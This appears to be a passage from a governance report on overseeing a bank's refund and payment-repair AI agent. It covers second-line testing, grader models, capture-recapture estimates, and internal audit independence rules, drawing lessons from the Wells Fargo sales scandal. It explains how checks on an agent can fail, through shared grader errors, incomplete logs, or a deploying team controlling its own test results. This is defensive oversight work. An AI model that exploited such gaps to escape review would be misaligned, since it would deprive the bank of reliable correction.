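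The retail division, called the Community Bank, monitored its own sales conduct. Its risk managers answered mainly to the head of the business, and the bank's chief risk officer depended on the division's risk officer for information. When the division head learned that a regional executive had discussed sales pressure with the chief risk officer, she told the executive to stop. The division's risk officer disputed figures on dismissals, and a report to the board's risk committee then omitted the figures.

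In a later decision against that risk officer, the OCC (2025) found that she had failed to disclose to examiners the thresholds used in the division's monitoring. The OCC fined her $10 million, according to MLex's *US OCC fines three ex-Wells Fargo execs $18.5 million* (2025). A low number of flagged employees can mean that few misbehaved or that the threshold was too high to catch most of those who did. The same ambiguity arises when software flags an AI agent's doubtful refunds.

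Some of the failures look more like ignorance. Well into 2015, people in the bank's control functions believed that the misconduct had not harmed customers, because they counted only financial harm such as fees and penalties. They considered an unauthorized account harmless if it cost the customer nothing. The chief executive heard that the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's employees each year for such misconduct and, assuming it had caught every offender, concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs correctly.

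Even the division's leaders may not have wanted the misconduct to continue. The directors thought the division head and her risk officer probably withheld information so they could deal with the problem on their own terms. A team that deploys an agent seems quite likely to have the same motive. A manager who finds a fault on Monday might sincerely plan to fix it by Friday and see no reason to tell the second line.

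The directors' account of motives may be incomplete, because they had their own oversight to defend and the division head declined to be interviewed. An agent's deploying team also has much less power than the head of a large retail division, and a refund process has no close equivalent to sales goals for thousands of employees. But the team may control the agent's log, the test standard, the choice of cases and the report of the results. If it controls all four, a second line that only reads the report depends on the team much as the chief risk officer depended on the division.

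### False alarms from people who know the process less well

The deploying team can reasonably object that its own reviewers know why a refund that looks wrong may be right, and that outside testers who don't know will waste everyone's time. For example, managers may have agreed that customers in hospital can have a second goodwill refund, and a tester who has only the written policy would count each of those refunds as an error.

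Even a low rate of false alarms can distort the results. Suppose the testers find the same nine real errors but also wrongly flag 1% of the 988 correct refunds, or about ten. They would then report 19 errors, a rate of 1.9%, and more than half would be false. The capture-recapture estimate would rise to 4 × 19 ÷ 3, or about 25. The testers' raw rate would be nearly as far from the true 1.2% as the team's 0.4%.

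The bank should therefore settle the disagreements before calculating anything. The two groups disagree about 17 refunds, 16 flagged only by the testers and one flagged only by the team. Resolving them at half an hour each would take eight and a half hours. The deploying team should explain each case, but the person responsible for the refund policy should decide. If the exception for customers in hospital is genuine, that person can add it to the policy, which will help the next tester and possibly the agent.

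False alarms are also easier to correct than missed errors. If a tester flags a correct refund, someone can review it and overrule the tester, but if both groups pass a wrong refund, nobody has a reason to reopen it.

The deploying team knows the process well, which is a reason to consult it but not to leave the judgment to it. Wells Fargo's auditors told the directors' lawyers that finding the root causes of risks was the business's job, partly because the business knew its own operations better. It probably did, but the division's leaders also preferred to blame individual employees rather than the sales goals.

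### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy covers every blind spot, so the bank should choose according to the type of error it is most worried about.

| Remedy | What it can expose | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Independently written test standard | A rule that the deploying team has misread | Actions missing from the sampling frame |
| Reperformance without sight of the first grade | Careless or lenient grading | Errors that a shared standard accepts |
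| Different model as grader | Mistakes peculiar to the agent's model | Mistakes that most models make |
| Complaints and returned payments | Missing actions, and harm that the standard ignores | Errors that nobody outside the bank notices or minds |
| Rotation of staff | Habits and personal loyalties | Problems with the frame, the standard or the reporting line |

An independently written standard should usually come first, because it is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the eight errors in the example. A second-line author should write it from the policy and the law, without seeing the agent's instructions or the team's standard. The bank can then apply both standards to the same refunds and examine the cases where the results differ. If the policy is ambiguous, both authors may still make the same wrong assumption, so it helps to have the policy's owner decide a few difficult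 cases in writing.

Reperformance is most useful with that standard. Hiding the first grade and the agent's explanation keeps the testers from simply agreeing with them, and unannounced selection gives reviewers a reason to be careful with every case. Neither precaution helps if the testers then apply the calendar-year rule.

A grader model from a different supplier can still share many of the errors of the model it checks. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as similar between leading models from different companies as between models from the same company. Errors were much less similar between leading models and smaller, less accurate ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

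But the smaller models were right only 66% of the time. If one of them graded refunds at that level, it might catch a little over half of the errors that a leading model missed, while wrongly flagging about a third of the correct refunds. People would then spend over 30 hours reading more than 300 false alarms for every 1,000 refunds. A bank could use disagreements between the models to choose cases for human review, but it shouldn't settle them by a vote among the models.

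Hossain et al. and Kim et al. both recommend checking AI graders against answers that people have verified. The ten confirmed errors in the example are too few for this, so the bank would have to add errors from earlier months or plant some.

Complaints and returned payments are valuable because they don't depend on the bank's idea of a correct action. A supplier who has not received $62,000 will complain even if the agent's log shows a successful repair. But customers rarely complain about refunds they aren't owed, so this remedy would probably find none of the eight errors in the example. It works better for finding refunds that the agent wrongly refuses and payments that don't reach the intended recipient.

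The second line should collect these signals directly from the complaints system and the payment network. At Wells Fargo, some employees entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey dissatisfied customers. In one case, a branch manager and her staff falsified numbers, which led to the deletion of at least 192. The bank can also test its reviewers by putting 50 actions that drew justified complaints into their normal queue, without the complaints attached, and counting how many they mark as wrong.

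Rotation alone is the weakest of these remedies. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false readings were still common. The next auditor also depended on the plant for work. Moving reviewers between the call center and payment operations every year might break some habits, but the newcomers would learn the calendar-year rule from the same manual.

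## What internal audit tests and what it should not run

If second-line testers learned the calendar-year rule for goodwill refunds from the deploying team's manual, they will pass the same wrong refunds as that team, and internal audit is the last line inside the bank that could notice. Auditors can judge a check fairly only if they are not responsible for it, so they may test every check on the agent but should not run any.

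### From the list of processes to the root cause

Audit starts with the inventory of processes that appendix D calls for. An agent can easily be missing from it, because a department that hands an old process to an agent may not think of the process as new. The bank's central register of AI uses may also be incomplete, so auditors shouldn't simply copy it. The Federal Reserve's *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* (2013) suggests other sources, including the general ledger, approvals of new products, and lists of major systems. At the illustrative bank, auditors could list every automated login that posted to the ledger last month and find out who owns each one.

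The inventory should list the agent's refunds and payment repairs separately. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve warns against obscuring a high-risk activity inside a unit with a lower risk rating. The agent repairs at least $25 million in large payments a month, but if auditors listed it only under call-center refunds, they might audit it only every three or four years.

Auditors then assess whether each check makes sense and whether it works. The table gives some possible tests.

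| What audit assesses | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Limits on refunds | Calculate how much the bank would lose if the agent repeated one error until the daily cap stopped it |
| Choice of payments that need approval | Compare the list with the past year's most harmful errors |
| Reconciliation | Match one day's log and ledger again from the original data |
| Deploying team's reviews | Regrade some of them, including cases the second line has not seen |
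| Second-line testing | Regrade a sample of the actions that the testers passed |

The Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025), a benchmark for auditors in the UK and Ireland, asks them to assess the quality of the first two lines' work as well as the process they followed. It also warns against a "tick box" approach that looks only at design. An auditor can check the process by confirming that a person approved all 500 large repairs, but has to examine some of the payments to assess the quality of the work.

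Appendix D also expects auditors to find root causes and judge how promptly the first two lines resolve problems. In a hypothetical example, an update on March 2 causes the agent to get 2% of its actions wrong, or about 66 a day. A customer complains on March 4, the quality reviewers confirm the error on March 9, and engineers restore the previous version on March 20. By then the agent has taken about 1,190 wrong actions, about 1,060 of them after the complaint.

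The engineers might blame the update. An auditor would also want to know why the complaint took five days to reach the reviewers, and why nobody held the affected refunds between March 9 and March 20. Perhaps the complaints department doesn't know when the bank updates an agent. If so, the same weakness affects the bank's other agents, and fixing this agent's instructions will not remove it.

When the deploying team reports that it has fixed the problem, the Federal Reserve expects auditors to validate the fix before closing the issue. For higher-risk issues, they should test the fix directly, over a period long enough to show that it lasts. Here they might review new refunds in April and again in June, after the agent's next few updates.

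### Regrading 59 refunds

Suppose the second-line testers read 598 refunds in half a year, mark two wrong, pass 596, and report an error rate of 0.3%. Audit randomly selects 59 of the 596 passes and regrades them using the bank's policy and the customers' account histories, without seeing the testers' notes. At six minutes each, this takes about six hours.

If audit finds all 59 sampled passes correct, it can say with 95% confidence that under 5% of the testers' passes overall are wrong. The bank uses the same calculation to size its samples of the agent's work.

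The result does not confirm the testers' 0.3% error rate, because nearly 30 of the 596 passes could still be wrong. With the two known errors, that would make the error rate in the testers' sample about 5%. The auditors can tell the audit committee that the testers are probably not passing large numbers of bad refunds. To show that under 1% of the passes are wrong, the auditors would have to spend 23 hours regrading about 234 of the 596 and find no errors.

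If one of the 59 is wrong, the upper limit rises from 5% to about 7.8%, but the reason for the error matters more than the new limit. A misread amount may be an isolated slip, but a tester who applied the calendar-year rule has probably passed every similar refund, so the auditors can search all 596 for customers who received two goodwill refunds within 12 months.

All 59 will also stand if the auditors misunderstand the policy the same way the testers did, so audit needs its own test standard.

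### Rules that keep auditors out of the work they examine

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, bar auditors from assessing activities they were previously responsible for. Under the standards, an auditor is presumed not to be objective when giving assurance on an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months. The risk is that auditors would be reviewing their own work, as compliance does when it tests its own approvals.

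The Chartered IIA's code, which also took effect in January 2025, adds that internal audit at a financial firm should not be responsible for, or part of, the risk, compliance, finance or other control functions. *New internal audit code to strengthen corporate governance*, an article about the code by the accountants' body ICAEW, quotes a warning against making internal audit "mark its own homework".

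The Federal Reserve's policy statement is the most specific about controls. Auditors may recommend control standards, and they may review procedures before the bank adopts them, but they must not be responsible for designing, installing or operating controls. The statement covers institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, including holding companies such as the illustrative bank's parent. The Federal Reserve issued the statement in 2013 and revised it in October 2025 to remove references to reputational risk.

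None of these rules was written for AI agents, so a bank has to work out how they apply.

### Commenting on a launch without approving it

Auditors may comment on an agent's controls before launch, and early comments are valuable because the bank can add a missing limit before any customer loses money. For example, an auditor might point out that the bank has not capped total refunds per customer. The deploying team would then choose a cap, the second line would approve it, and the engineers would code it. An auditor who chose the figure and wrote the rule would have designed a control.

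If audit has advised on an agent and later gives assurance on it, the Institute of Internal Auditors requires the head of audit to confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and to assign staff accordingly. The simplest arrangement is to assign a different auditor.

Internal audit should not approve an agent's launch. If the agent cannot go live without audit's signature, the signature is a control and audit operates it. An auditor who later found that the agent had been unfit for launch would be criticizing the audit department's own decision. The same problem can arise from a launch checklist with a box for "internal audit: no objection", because the project team will treat a tick as permission to launch and will not launch without it. The checklist could instead record that audit received the documents and include audit's comments.

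Auditors can still oppose a launch. The Federal Reserve allows them to recommend restricting a business activity until it has effective controls, and they can take the recommendation to the audit committee. In the UK, the Chartered IIA asks auditors to decide promptly whether a major change, such as a new product or an outsourcing deal, is risky enough to need their attention. If it is, they assess whether the information used to decide on the change is fair and balanced. At the illustrative bank's UK subsidiary, they might check whether the launch proposal included the agent's results on messy addresses as well as tidy ones.

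### Monitoring that turns into a control

The Federal Reserve encourages auditors to monitor the bank continuously so that they can adjust their plans as risks change. A nightly audit check for duplicate refunds would fit this purpose. If duplicates doubled in May, auditors could bring forward a visit planned for November.

The trouble starts if the auditors send the list to payment operations each morning and staff there begin correcting the refunds on it. This helps customers, and nobody is likely to object. But after a few months, the engineers may decide they no longer need their own search for duplicates. Audit would then be running the bank's only check for duplicate refunds, and nobody independent would be testing it.

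Audit can check whether its program has become a control by considering what would happen if it switched the program off. If audit would only lose information, the program is still an audit tool. If some duplicate refunds would go uncorrected, the program is now a control, and audit should hand it over to the first line.

Audit's independence takes time to return after the handover. When the head of audit has temporary duties outside auditing, the Institute of Internal Auditors requires an independent third party to provide assurance on those duties while they last and for 12 months afterward. If audit handed over the program on June 30, 2027, a third party would have to examine the search for duplicates until June 30, 2028.

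Auditors can reduce the risk by reporting patterns instead of individual cases and by varying when they run the program. But they can't withhold a serious error just to protect their independence. An auditor who sees a $49,000 payment going to a stranger should call payment operations at once, then treat the failure to catch it as an audit finding.

### Auditing an agent that auditors helped design

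Suppose an engineer who helped build the repair agent joins internal audit on March 1, 2027. Under the Federal Reserve's policy statement, people recruited from elsewhere in the bank should not audit their former activities during their first year in audit, so the engineer should not audit the agent before March 2028. The Institute of Internal Auditors' 12-month presumption leads to the same date.

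The engineer may be the only person in audit who understands the agent well. It seems reasonable for the engineer to explain to colleagues how the agent works and what records it leaves, as a member of the deploying team would. But the engineer shouldn't choose the tests, grade the results or supervise the people who do.

Twelve months may be too short. If the engineer designed how the agent looks up addresses and the bank still uses that design in 2029, the engineer would still be judging their own work. Under the standards, the duty to avoid assessing one's former activities has no end date, and the 12 months are only the period in which a problem is presumed.

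A bank might also lend an auditor to the deploying team for a few months. If the auditor only gave advice, other auditors can examine the agent later. If the auditor designed part of the agent under the head of audit's direction, an outside firm should do the audit and report to the audit committee, because the whole audit department answers to someone with an interest in the result.

### When audit can rely on second-line tests

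Internal audit would waste money by repeating all of the second line's work, and the Chartered IIA asks auditors to identify duplicate controls. But its code forbids them to rely exclusively on risk, compliance or other control functions when they assess risks or decide how much to test. They may test less only after evaluating how effective the function is in the area they are auditing, so good second-line testing of refunds does not justify testing repairs less.

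Before relying on the refund tests, auditors at the illustrative bank could verify the following points, in this order.

| What to verify | How audit can check it |
|---|---|
| Independence | Confirm that no tester approved refunds, wrote the agent's instructions or reports to someone who did |
| Sampling frame | Rebuild one month's list of refunds from the ledger and compare it with the testers' list |
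| Test standard | Compare it with the refund policy and consumer protection law |
| Selection | Use the saved random numbers to confirm that nobody replaced a case |
| Grading | Regrade 59 passes |
| Follow-up | Trace the reported errors until the bank has corrected them |

The order saves effort. If the sampling frame is incomplete, the auditors should have the testers fix it before regrading anything.

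If the second line's work is good, audit can regrade 59 refunds in six hours instead of testing 299 of its own in 30 hours. But audit is then relying on the second line's grades, and the second line may be relying on a log that the deploying team prepared. If a refund were missing from that log, all three lines would miss it. Even then, audit should draw at least a small sample of its own directly from the ledger.

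Federal Reserve examiners may now also depend on internal audit's work. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told them in April not to repeat a bank's own validation that it has fixed a problem. Examiners should assess internal audit's validation and rely on it if it is satisfactory. They may do their own only if audit is ineffective, does not exist or has not validated the fix.

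The examiners must also withdraw a criticism promptly once the bank has fixed the problem, without testing whether the fix lasts. If the fix fails later, they can issue a new criticism. This avoids keeping a bank under criticism for months after it has done the work, but an agent that behaves well after a fix may go wrong again after the next update. Audit's later tests may be the only independent evidence of whether the fix lasted. At the illustrative bank, the memo would mainly affect the parent, because the OCC supervises the bank itself.

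*Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports that risk managers have warned that the United States is replacing supervisors with auditors and that this could compromise auditors' independence. The concern is plausible because an executive who wants a regulatory criticism lifted by year-end has a strong reason to press for a favorable validation from an auditor who works for the same bank.

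### What auditors can miss

Auditors who ask the engineers for all of last quarter's refunds are relying on the engineers to make the list complete. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards and the UK code both call for unrestricted access to the bank's records, so audit can have its own read-only login to the ledger and the payment system and extract the data itself. The Institute treats attempts to restrict this access as a possible impairment of independence, which the head of audit must raise with the board. If a vendor holds the agent's logs, the bank should secure audit's access in the contract.

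An audit department may also use a language model to regrade the agent's work. Leading models make many of the same errors, and a model from the agent's own vendor is an especially poor choice for a final check. It makes sense for people to regrade the 59 refunds, which takes only six hours, and to use the model to search for unusual cases elsewhere.

The necessary skill is harder to secure. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards allow auditors to take on work only if they have or can obtain the competence for it. The Federal Reserve expects audit managers to look for gaps in their staff's knowledge at least once a year and fill them by hiring, training, rotating staff or using outside firms. It notes that internal auditors generally receive at least 40 hours of training a year. That is probably enough time to learn to test an agent's permissions, but not to learn to find faults in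 its design.

Outside firms have conflicts too. US rules bar the accounting firm that audits a bank's financial statements from also providing its internal audit services. A consulting firm that helped build the agent would be reviewing its own work if it audited the agent. A bank that has used one large firm to audit its financial statements and another to help build the agent would therefore need a third to audit the agent.

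The evidence on whether audit departments are ready for agents is indirect. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables described a shortage of AI skills in second-line teams, and audit departments presumably recruit from the same small group of people. Deloitte found that most banks had fewer than half of their AI uses in a central register, which suggests that many auditors would struggle even to list the agents they should examine. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if banks feel unprepared. Neither source measured auditors' ability to test an agent.

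Timing is the other weakness. According to the Federal Reserve, banks with fixed audit cycles commonly cover everything in three or four years and should audit high-risk areas at least every 12 to 18 months. The illustrative agent takes 1.8 million actions in 18 months. If engineers release a new version every month, auditors' findings from March may be out of date before the audit committee reads them in May.

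Audit should therefore spend much of its time on how the bank controls changes. Auditors could pick three of the past year's 12 releases and check who decided whether each change was material, whether validators reviewed it, and whether the deploying team read a fresh sample afterwards. The findings would stay useful after the next release if the bank handled that release the same way.

They could also regrade 59 second-line passes each quarter for each of the three classes: refunds, smaller repairs and approved repairs. This would take about 71 hours a year, less than half of one auditor's working month. A new vendor, wider permissions or a sudden hold on refunds could trigger an extra visit, since under the UK code, audit plans should be flexible enough to deal with unplanned events.

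The Institute of Internal Auditors warns against judging auditors by the number of problems they find or the savings they impose on the activity under review. An auditor who earns more when the call center cuts costs has a reason to favor an agent that replaces clerks. Familiarity can also bias auditors, and the Chartered IIA's *Independence and Objectivity* recommends rotating them among areas. As with the quality reviewers, rotation can't correct a mistaken test standard.

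Under the UK code, auditors should review the bank's analysis of any serious failure, including audit's own role in it. If they had passed the faulty control, they would be reviewing their own work, so someone outside the department should examine audit's role. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends a full outside assessment of audit at least every five years. An agent updated monthly would change about 60 times in that period, so the audit committee could ask for a smaller outside review of audit's work on agents each year.
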